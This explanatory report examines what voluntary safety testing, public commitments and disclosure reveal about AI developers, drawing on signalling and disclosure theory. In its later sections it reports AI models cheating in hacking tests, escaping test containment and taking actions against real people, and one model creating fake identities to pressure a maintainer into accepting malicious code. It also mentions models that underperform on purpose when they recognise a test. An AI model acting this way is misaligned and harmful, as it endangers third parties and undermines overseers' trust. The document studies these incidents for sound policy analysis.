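# What Voluntary Participation in Safety Testing Reveals About an AI Developer

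## What can an AI developer volunteer for?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can let outsiders test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They can also answer questionnaires about their safety practices or sign public promises. No US federal law requires any of this, so companies choose whether to take part. Their choice draws attention partly because outsiders have little other evidence to judge them by. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed security practices and pre-release testing among the things the public knows too little about.

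People inside a company know a good deal more than outsiders, including which tests went badly and which fixes missed the deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's worries about model security months before one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The public heard about those worries only after the break-in.

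A developer may reveal some of this knowledge when it decides whether to allow outside testing. Similarly, a used-car seller who invites the buyer's mechanic to inspect the car reassures the buyer before the inspection begins. That reassurance could be misplaced, since the seller may know that this mechanic never checks the brakes. A refusal can also mislead, since the seller may only be in a hurry.

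Participation means a developer's choice to submit to an outside test, survey or commitment that no law requires. The evaluator is whoever runs the test or compiles the rating, whether a government institute, a non-profit, an academic team or a company. A non-participant is any developer absent from a programme, including one that nobody invited.

A signal is an action that observers use to infer something they can't see. The inference works only because the action has worse consequences for some people than for others. For example, a seller who invites a mechanic to inspect a car loses an hour if the car is sound, but loses the sale if the engine block is cracked.

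A selection effect is a difference between participants and non-participants that existed before the programme began. Members of a running club are fitter than their neighbours, but many of them were fitter before they joined. Likewise, if developers that accept testing have safer models, the testing may have improved the models, or careful developers may have been more willing to sign up. This self-selection makes it harder to judge whether testing works, but it is also what makes a developer's choice informative, because signing up is evidence of care only if careful developers do it more readily than careless ones.

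### Four kinds of programme

Government pre-release testing requires the most of a developer, which has to hand over an unreleased model. In the United States, the model goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). American developers can also give early access to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

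Developers often supply CAISI with versions of their models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse, say, to help with a cyberattack. Testing these versions lets evaluators measure what a model can do if someone gets around its refusals, while testing only the guarded version shows how well the refusals hold. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings.

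A developer can volunteer for a public commitment, which at first requires only a signature. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a document titled, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Duball, the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and enough authority for oversight staff to keep the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

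The signatories have since set dates for their commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The dates are more useful to an observer than the wording of the commitments, because in the new year anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

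Surveys and transparency indexes collect information about a developer without requiring access to its models. The evaluator sends a questionnaire, reads what the developer has published, or both, and turns the material into a score or grade. Two well-known examples are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The evaluator mostly has to take the developer's word for its survey answers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", in which companies publish information to a clear standard and somebody independent checks it. A questionnaire alone doesn't include that check. A developer that ignores the questionnaire may still receive a score based on public documents.

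Developers also hire or invite outside testers under private contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest description of one company's practice. Some outside teams run their own tests on early versions of a model. Before GPT-5 came out, they tested its offensive hacking, its planning of laboratory work and its tendency to deceive its overseers, among other things. Other outsiders review OpenAI's methods. When the company was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, it retrained copies to be as dangerous as possible to see how far a malicious user could get. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the procedure, and changed it in response. OpenAI also asks subject specialists to try tasks from their own field and judge how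 much the model would help a novice.

The terms leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, for accuracy as well as confidentiality. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has made public, confidential material includes the tester's own findings and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

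### Tests that need no consent

Some tests involve no decision by the developer. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, test it and retrain it to remove the safeguards. If the company sells access through an app or a programming interface, an evaluator can open an account like any other customer. These tests provide evidence about the model but not about the developer's willingness to be tested, because the developer wasn't asked to agree to them. Publishing the weights is in a sense a decision to let anyone test the model, but companies have commercial reasons to publish that have nothing to do with scrutiny.

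Testing a model without the developer's consent has limits. It usually starts after release, when any harm may already be under way, and if the model is sold as a service, testers can reach only the version with safeguards. Ordinary customers seldom see the full chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI gave several of its chosen testers direct access to it. Those notes can expose a model that underperforms on purpose because it has recognised a test. Testers without consent also face legal risk, so proposals for outside testing often include "safe harbors", legal protections for evaluators, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions from the confidentiality clause, while results from unreleased versions need written approval.

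A test that doesn't need a developer's consent can cover both developers that volunteer and those that don't, so it comes closest to an independent check on whether the volunteers are any safer.

### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US government signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 through the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

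For twenty months those two companies were the only ones with agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said it had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then the emphasis had moved from safety research to national security. Meta was not among the five companies, though it signed the September accord.

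According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model or disclose what it knows, and it cannot delay or block a release. Companies may withdraw at any time. A company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally decline the test and release the model anyway.

A developer that can leave at any time in effect decides again with each new model whether to take part, so an agreement signed in 2024 is weak evidence that the company submitted a model it finished in 2026. NIST's notice gives the total number of CAISI's evaluations but doesn't list the models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones a company held back.

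President Trump added a separate arrangement by executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, and the order contains no mention of CAISI. The framework has three parts:

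- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
- If the model does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose together which partners get the model early.

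The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Summaries often make the small mistake of describing them as days before public release, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) do in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Thirty days is also a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that allows the government two days has formally taken part as much as one that allows thirty. A draft from May had set the maximum at 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Daily and colleagues cite reporting by Politico that the administration withdrew that draft after David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. Both versions rule out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

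Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but has not made the contents public. The tests measure hacking ability. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, wrote that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them, and cited a report that OpenAI and Google were also invited. If a smaller developer was not invited, its absence from the tests would not amount to a refusal.

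By November 2026, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Three readings of the decision to take part

When a company announces that it will accept testing, there are at least three possible explanations: it may be safer than its rivals, it may expect to pass, or it may want good publicity or relief from pressure. The announcement looks the same in each case, so an observer can distinguish the explanations only by how the company behaves later. More than one can be true of the same company. OpenAI's stated reasons for using outside testers include catching its own blind spots and building trust in its safeguards.

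If participation reflects a developer's greater care about safety in general, that care should also show where no evaluator is looking, such as in how the developer secures its own test environments or how quickly it reports an accident. The developer should also keep submitting models after an embarrassing result and sometimes delay a release because of what a tester found.

A narrower explanation is that the developer is confident of the result, probably because it has run a similar test in-house and done well. It should then do well on the test itself but participate unevenly, submitting one model promptly and holding back a less promising one or sending it late. We can infer little from this about risks the test doesn't cover. When a test measures ability, as the American hacking tests do, a model can look harmless because it is not very capable, so a confident developer may have a weak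 model and have taken no special care.

If the motive is marketing or pressure, developers should join in clusters, after a scandal or when legislation looks likely, and should prefer programmes that demand little and attract notice. Their conduct should be much the same before and after, and their interest should fade along with the attention. The Next Web leans towards this explanation. It argues that companies that take part look responsible while companies that refuse invite regulation, and that the agreements serve partly to keep mandatory oversight away. Mandatory testing is a real possibility. Daily and colleagues quote Senator Josh Hawley, who responded to the June order by calling for his own bill to make reporting and monitoring compulsory. But The Next Web also concedes that an administration that favours light regulation is not much of a threat.

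The dates fit fairly well with developers signing under pressure. The May 2026 agreements came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The government finished its framework days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. But a developer that was alarmed by Mythos and wanted expert help would have signed in the same month. To distinguish it from a developer that wanted cover, an observer would need to know whether each kept submitting its riskiest models after the alarm had passed.

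## When does taking part separate safer developers from others?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a choice reveals something the chooser already knows. His paper, *Job Market Signaling*, deals with employers who can't tell strong applicants from weak ones, so they look at education instead. Spence assumed, for the sake of argument, that education teaches nothing useful, and asked whether employers could still learn anything about applicants from their degrees.

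In his simplest example, weak applicants are worth 1 to an employer and strong applicants are worth 2. Applicants know which they are. They can buy any amount of education, but studying is harder for weak applicants, so each unit costs them 1 and costs strong applicants 0.5. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units is strong, and pay those people 2 and everyone else 1. Getting 1.5 units raises an applicant's wage by 1, but it would cost a weak applicant 1.5 and a strong applicant 0.75, so only the strong study. Employers then find that every educated applicant is strong and every other applicant is weak, so they have no reason to change their belief.

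This outcome is separating, because the two groups act differently. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work as well as 1.5. If the requirement were below 1, weak applicants would study too. The outcome would then be pooling, because both groups would act alike, and employers couldn't use a degree to tell them apart. If it were above 2, nobody would study.

Above all, the action must cost the worse type more than the better type. High cost alone isn't enough. If education cost everyone 0.75, both groups would buy it, and if it cost everyone 1.5, neither would. Employers' beliefs matter too. If employers ignored degrees, nobody would have a reason to get one, and that situation could also last indefinitely.

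### Putting a price on being tested

A developer that agrees to outside testing spends staff time, may delay a release, and risks testers finding something damaging. The staff time and delay are much the same for a careful company and a careless one, but the risk should be higher for the careless one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing costs a developer 5 whatever the result, and a damaging finding costs it another 100 in lost customers, bad press and official attention. A safe developer has a 10% chance of such a finding, and an unsafe one has a 60% chance. Both gain the same amount, B, from being seen to take part.

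The safe developer expects to lose 15 (5 plus a tenth of 100), and the unsafe developer expects to lose 65 (5 plus 60). If B is below 15, nobody joins. Between 15 and 65 only safe developers join, and above 65 everybody does. Suppose half of all developers are safe. When B is 40, an observer who sees a developer sign up can conclude that it is safe before the test begins. The observer's estimate stays at 50% when B is 80, because both kinds of developer sign up.

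When every developer takes part, the test can still help identify safer developers if someone publishes the results. Nine in ten safe developers and four in ten unsafe ones would finish without a damaging finding, so a clean result raises the probability that a developer is safe from 50% to 69%, and a damaging one lowers it to 14%. An observer who knows only that the developer agreed to testing would still put the probability at 50%.

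If the results stay secret and a damaging finding costs only 10, the safe developer joins when B exceeds 6 and the unsafe one when B exceeds 11. Both therefore join at a B of 40, whereas in the earlier case only the safe one did. Secrecy makes it easier to recruit developers to a programme, but membership then reveals less about how safe they are.

The width of the informative range is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the loss from a finding, which in this example is half that loss. The fixed cost of 5 does not affect the width. If an evaluator demanded more paperwork and raised that cost to 50, the range would only move upwards, and at a B of 40 the safe developers would decline to take part as well.

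| Case | Safe developer joins if B exceeds | Unsafe developer joins if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A finding costs 100 | 15 | 65 |
| A finding costs 10, as when results are secret | 6 | 11 |
| A finding costs 100 and the fixed cost is 50 | 60 | 110 |
| No test follows, so there is nothing to find | 5 | 5 |
| A finding costs a safe developer 700 and an unsafe one 100 | 75 | 65 |

Spence's condition fails in the last row. A developer known for caution may have far more to lose from an embarrassing result than one that nobody expected much from. In the example, if the safe developer would lose more than 600 from a finding, testing costs it more than it costs an unsafe developer, even though its model is much less likely to fail. At a B of 70, only unsafe developers would join. It is hard to say how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that the risk of exposure always deters careless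 developers more.

Treating B as a fixed sum is also a simplification. In Spence's model the reward depends on what employers believe, and a reputation for safety should likewise depend on what observers believe. Suppose that a developer gains 80 if observers are certain it is safe, and proportionally less if they are less certain. If only safe developers joined, joining would be worth 80, and some unsafe developers would find it worth the risk. As they joined, observers would trust participants less and the reward would fall, until it reached 65 and no further unsafe developer gained by joining. By then about 23% of the unsafe developers would have joined, and 81% of participants would be safe. So joining remains fairly good evidence of safety when the reward is purely reputational. Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the developer's safety, such as a government contract open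 only to participants, don't shrink as unsafe developers join, so they can lead every developer to join.

### What the developer believes

All of this assumes that developers know their own chance of a damaging finding. In practice, a developer compares B with its estimate of that chance, which may be wrong.

When B is 40, a developer will join if it puts its chance of a bad result below 35%, since 5 plus 35 is 40. So joining shows that its estimate is below 35%. An unsafe developer that believes its chance is 10%, when it is really 60%, will join just as a safe one would. It loses 25 on average by joining, but only finds that out afterwards. If two in five unsafe developers make this mistake, only 71% of participants are safe, compared with 100% in the simple model. A safe developer can also overestimate its chance of a bad result, and will stay out if it puts that chance at 50%.

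Developers that test their own models less are probably more overconfident about them. A company that tests thoroughly will know about many of its models' faults, while one that has barely looked knows of fewer reasons to worry. Willingness to be tested could therefore reflect ignorance as easily as care. An observer can partly check for this by asking whether the developer ran comparable tests before it invited outside testers, and what it found.

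Experience should correct some of these mistakes. A damaging finding gives an overconfident developer reason to raise its estimate of the chance of another. If it still submits its next model, either it believes it has fixed the problem or it values taking part more than the observer supposed. The first explanation is good news about safety, and a developer that has never had a bad result can't provide it. An observer may therefore learn more from a developer's decision to take part again after a bad result than from its original decision.

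### Costly signals in AI governance research

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of signalling to AI. It is mainly about how governments can read each other's intentions and those of companies. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it backed down or broke its word, and describes four ways a signal can be costly.

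The first is "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. CSET includes public commitments to test AI models in this category. Spence's condition can hold for such promises, because a developer that expects bad results is more likely to want to back out later, and so risks more by promising. But backing out is embarrassing only if somebody notices. If a signatory of the White House accord misses the December deadline for hiring an auditor, the failure will be public, whereas a signatory that quietly neglects its "internal controls" may avoid any embarrassment.

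A company pays sunk costs at the start, for example by building a large testing facility. In the worked example, such a cost is like the increase from 5 to 50, which both types of developer pay equally. It separates them only if the facility is worth more to a developer that intends to use it.

Installment costs come due over time, and CSET gives continuing verification of AI systems as an example. The report's case study of companies also treats Anthropic's decision to delay its first chatbot, Claude, as an installment cost, since the company gave up revenue by waiting. Repeated testing is similar. If a developer had to submit three models in turn to earn the same B, the expected cost would be 45 for the safe developer and 195 for the unsafe one, and the range of B in which joining is informative would be three times as wide.

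Reducible costs, the fourth kind, are paid up front but can be recovered later. One example is investment in models whose inner workings people can interpret, which may eventually pay for itself. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. This makes the theory harder to apply, because an official may estimate that a bad result would cost a company 100 when the company expects it to cost 10.

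In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) defines a "beneficence signal" as any way developers express that their technology, and how they build it, will benefit society. Examples include agreeing to independent audits, ethical principles, and scores on fairness measures. Such a signal is meaningful only if the companies that send it tend to behave well.

Some signals are much easier to fake than others. A gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't jump as high. Poisonous frogs warn predators off with bright colours, which harmless frogs copy. Rosenstock argues that making a signal costly and making it hard to fake are the same remedy described in two ways. On this view, an unsafe developer can sign a testing agreement much as a harmless frog can copy the colours, but it would find a clean result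 harder to fake, at least if the test is good.

Rosenstock is sceptical about reading intentions from promises. If two companies make the same ethical commitment, one sincerely and one for show, outsiders have no direct way to tell them apart. Even sincerity may not help much, because a company's safety principles can fail to predict what it will do under commercial pressure even when the people who drafted them meant every word. Rosenstock also warns that a signal loses meaning once people reward it for its own sake, as happens in the example when B rises above 65. And sending the signal must not be so burdensome that honest companies can't do it.

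Both works explain what would have to be true for participation to be informative, but neither tests these ideas on data about which developers took part and how safe they turned out to be. Some evidence supports one of the conditions, that a developer risks being hurt by a test.

### What testing has cost the developers that allowed it

In July 2026, AISI published results on cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data without breaking set rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The headlines were about OpenAI and Anthropic and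 left out developers whose models AISI hadn't tested for cheating, though nothing in the results suggests that those developers' models would have cheated less.

AISI published a worse finding weeks later, in August. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks over 122 runs. In ten runs, models took actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

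The theory assumes that a damaging finding is mainly the fault of the developer's model, but here the evaluator shared the blame. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI acknowledged that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, but pointed out that the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

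Mistakes by evaluators weaken the signal because they can hurt safe developers too. Suppose that in the worked example a fifth of tests are botched and produce a damaging finding however good the model is. The safe developer's chance of a bad result rises from 10% to 28%, and the unsafe developer's from 60% to 68%. Safe developers now join only if B exceeds 33, up from 15, while the threshold for unsafe ones rises from 65 to 73. The increase is larger for safe developers, the ones an evaluator would most like to attract.

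Public discussion doesn't always sort out who was at fault. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had separate incidents in which tests spilled into the real world. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped these incidents together although the failures were different. For example, OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, while AISI had deliberately provided a way out.

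AISI's fuller account came in October and was more critical of Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had attacked the maintainer, a real person, because it believed he was part of the exercise. They returned to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test. A simulator then answered the model's commands so that nothing reached the internet.

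With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm real people. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", looking for bad arguments that its plan was acceptable. This makes it difficult to blame the whole incident on AISI's faulty set-up.

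The same experiment also shows that such findings fall unevenly, because a company that shares less gives investigators less to report. All seven models in it came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and six frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers could read the models' full private reasoning and run them with the hacking filters off, and Anthropic had agreed terms under which a few people on each side could study the unredacted records. Much of the most damaging detail is available only because the developers cooperated.

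The burden this placed on Anthropic is hard to quantify, though the bad publicity is easy to see. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) named both companies in its headline and quoted Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable AI agents safely. The incident also created a good deal of work for Anthropic, whose *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed.

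Anthropic had already had similar incidents in tests built by a different partner. Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into real systems on four occasions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records for further cases, which found none as serious. The fixed cost of 5 in the example looks small next to work on that scale.

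In early September, between AISI's two reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed it. The decision is hard to interpret because Jones reports no reason for it and two explanations are plausible. Anthropic may have raised its estimate of the chance of a damaging finding. In the worked example, a developer whose estimate rose from 10% to 50% would stay out at a B of 40. Or Anthropic may have skipped the institute because it was at first offering the model only to American organisations and coordinating wider access with the US government.

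Anthropic also kept working with AISI. The October experiments included Mythos 5.1, so the institute still studied the model within weeks of its release. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in the same July test, let AISI test its new Astra model in the week that Mythos 5.1 came out. If the summer's findings had made the drawbacks of testing too great, both companies would probably have pulled back further. How Anthropic handles its next few models will be better evidence than one missed test.

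## Why does staying out not always mean bad news?

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, a suspicious observer could have concluded that the company had something to hide. Around 1980, economists worked out conditions under which such suspicion is always correct. Their theory covers voluntary disclosure, in which someone chooses whether to reveal information that others can check once they have it.

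*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because buyers will count the apples at home, but he may be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, the box is empty. This reasoning holds even if the buyers have never dealt with him and he has no competitors.

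Suppose five AI developers have scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. Observers know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can publish its score for free or stay silent, and wants observers to rate it as highly as possible.

If every developer is silent, observers rate each one at the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 would be rated higher if they published, so they do. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Observers now know that the only silent developer has 20, so it gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

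*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result without going step by step. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product, and he can hide any of them but can't falsify them. He can always reveal everything, so he will never settle for a lower rating than the full data would earn him. For the five developers, this means that observers underrate nobody. Observers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they underrate nobody, they can't overrate anybody either, and every rating must be accurate. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

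The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Publishing a score costs nothing.
- Every developer has a score, and observers know that it does.
- Observers can check a published score, so nobody can lie.
- Observers notice when a developer withholds its score, and draw the right conclusion.
- Everyone agrees which scores are better.
- Observers have no other evidence about how safe each developer is.

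### When publishing costs something

Suppose that publishing a score reduces a developer's payoff by 15, measured in the same units as the ratings. While silence is worth 60, the developers with scores of 80 and 100 still publish, since they are left with 65 and 85. Silence is then worth 40, so the developer with 60 publishes and is left with 45. Silence is now worth 30. The developer with 40 would be left with only 25 if it published, so it stays silent and the process stops. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst developer.

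*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia model disclosure as costly. Verrecchia found that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it, according to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001). In the example, if the cost rose to 25, the developer with 60 would stay silent too. Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. So a vague test should leave more developers silent than an exact one.

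Observers' initial beliefs can also matter. If they had started by rating silent developers at 20, the developer that scored 40 would have paid the 15 to publish, because the remaining 25 is better than 20. Only the worst developer would then have stayed silent, so the observers' suspicion would have been correct. Either outcome could last with the same scores and the same cost.

Jovanovic concluded that firms disclose more than is best for society, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure. The example shows one possible reason. Three developers spend a total of 45 on publishing, but the five ratings still add up to 300, so the money has only moved esteem from some developers to others. Jovanovic cautions that the conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can lie. The model also describes a market, whereas a dangerous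 AI system could hurt people who never bought it.

### When there may be nothing to publish

Ronald Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied firms that may have no information to disclose. Suppose there are 100 developers, spread evenly over the five scores, and only half have been tested. Observers can't tell which ones. If being tested has nothing to do with safety, the 50 untested developers would have scored 60 on average if tested.

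Of the 50 tested developers, the 20 with scores of 20 or 40 stay silent. Observers therefore see 70 silent developers. Fifty of them are untested, with an average of 60 and no results to hide, and the other 20 average 30. The average for all 70 is about 51, so developers with 60 do better by publishing, while those with 40 do better by staying silent. Silence now puts a developer's rating only about 9 points below the overall average, compared with 40 points when unraveling is complete.

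The table shows how the example changes under different assumptions, when observers start by rating silence at 60.

| Assumption changed | Scores that developers hide | What silence is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Publishing costs 15 | 20 and 40 | 30 |
| Publishing costs 25 | 20, 40 and 60 | 40 |
| One developer in ten has no score | 20 | 34 |
| Half of developers have no score | 20 and 40 | 51 |
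| Half have no score and publishing costs 15 | 20, 40 and 60 | 52.5 |

A developer's silence is a much weaker sign of bad results when observers think many developers haven't run the test. As a test becomes routine, fewer developers can plausibly claim never to have run it, so silence becomes a worse sign even if no developer has become less safe.

### When showing good news looks bad

So far, this report has assumed that publishing a good score can only help a developer. Countersignalling means declining to show good evidence because one's reputation is already strong. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To described it in 2002 in a model with three types of people. Weak types don't send the signal because it would take too much money or effort. Middling types send it to avoid being mistaken for weak ones. Strong types can expect the audience to have heard good things about them elsewhere, so they are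 unlikely to be mistaken for weak types if they don't send it, and not sending it distinguishes them from middling types.

In that model, the signal is costly, but *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) shows that people may also withhold good news when disclosing it is free. To adapt one of its examples to AI developers, suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that any developer scoring 40 or above can show a certificate. Observers also hear a good or bad rumour about each developer. The chance of a good rumour rises with safety, from 40% for a developer at 40 to 90% for one at 90.

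If nobody shows the certificate, observers rate developers with good rumours at 67 and those with bad ones at 33. A developer at 40 can then expect a rating of about 47, and one at 90 can expect about 63. If observers believe that any developer showing the certificate only just qualified for it, they would rate that developer at 40, so nobody shows it. This belief is somewhat reasonable, because among the developers that qualify, the one at 40 would lose the least by showing its certificate.

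The same example has another stable outcome, in which every qualified developer shows the certificate and silence implies a score below 40. The example doesn't determine which outcome will occur. A tougher standard would rule out the first. If the certificate required 60, a developer at 60 could expect about 53 by staying quiet and at least 60 by showing it, so some developer would always disclose. Harbaugh and To find that some developers will also disclose if initial expectations of them are low or if the scale of grades is sufficiently fine.

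Their evidence comes from economics lecturers with doctorates at 26 departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 5% used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 27% at other universities. On course syllabuses, the figures were 1% and 41%. The theory predicts this, since people can already infer that a lecturer at a more prestigious university is qualified. But differences in departmental customs could produce the same pattern.

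### How people read silence in an experiment

In real markets, it is hard to tell why a firm is silent. A restaurant that doesn't post its hygiene grade may be hiding a bad one, saving itself trouble or relying on its reputation. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory, where they could rule out most of these explanations.

For the 2018 revision of the paper, 324 people each played 45 rounds of a game, with a new random partner each time. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Reporting was free, and receivers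 knew that every sender had a number. According to the theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

The experiment had three versions. In one, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In another, they switched roles at random, again without feedback. In the third, they switched roles and learned the true number after every round.

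| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who hid a 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Senders who hid a 2 | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Senders who hid a 3 | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Senders who hid a 4 | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Senders who hid a 5 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

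Senders with the top scores mostly reported them, as the theory predicts, but unraveling stopped at a score of 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when a sender stayed silent. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect a guess of about 2.25 by staying silent, and had no reason to report the score.

Receivers understood that senders hid their 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. They estimated that senders reported 27% to 32% of 2s, but senders actually reported 42% to 50%. Playing as a sender in some rounds didn't make people noticeably more suspicious as receivers. Larger rewards didn't either, since receivers lost about the same share of their potential earnings when the researchers raised the stakes tenfold.

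Feedback after each round helped receivers guess more accurately. In the last 15 rounds of the version with feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when senders were silent, and the true average was 1.46. Players who kept the same role and got no feedback still guessed 2.18, against a true average of 1.59.

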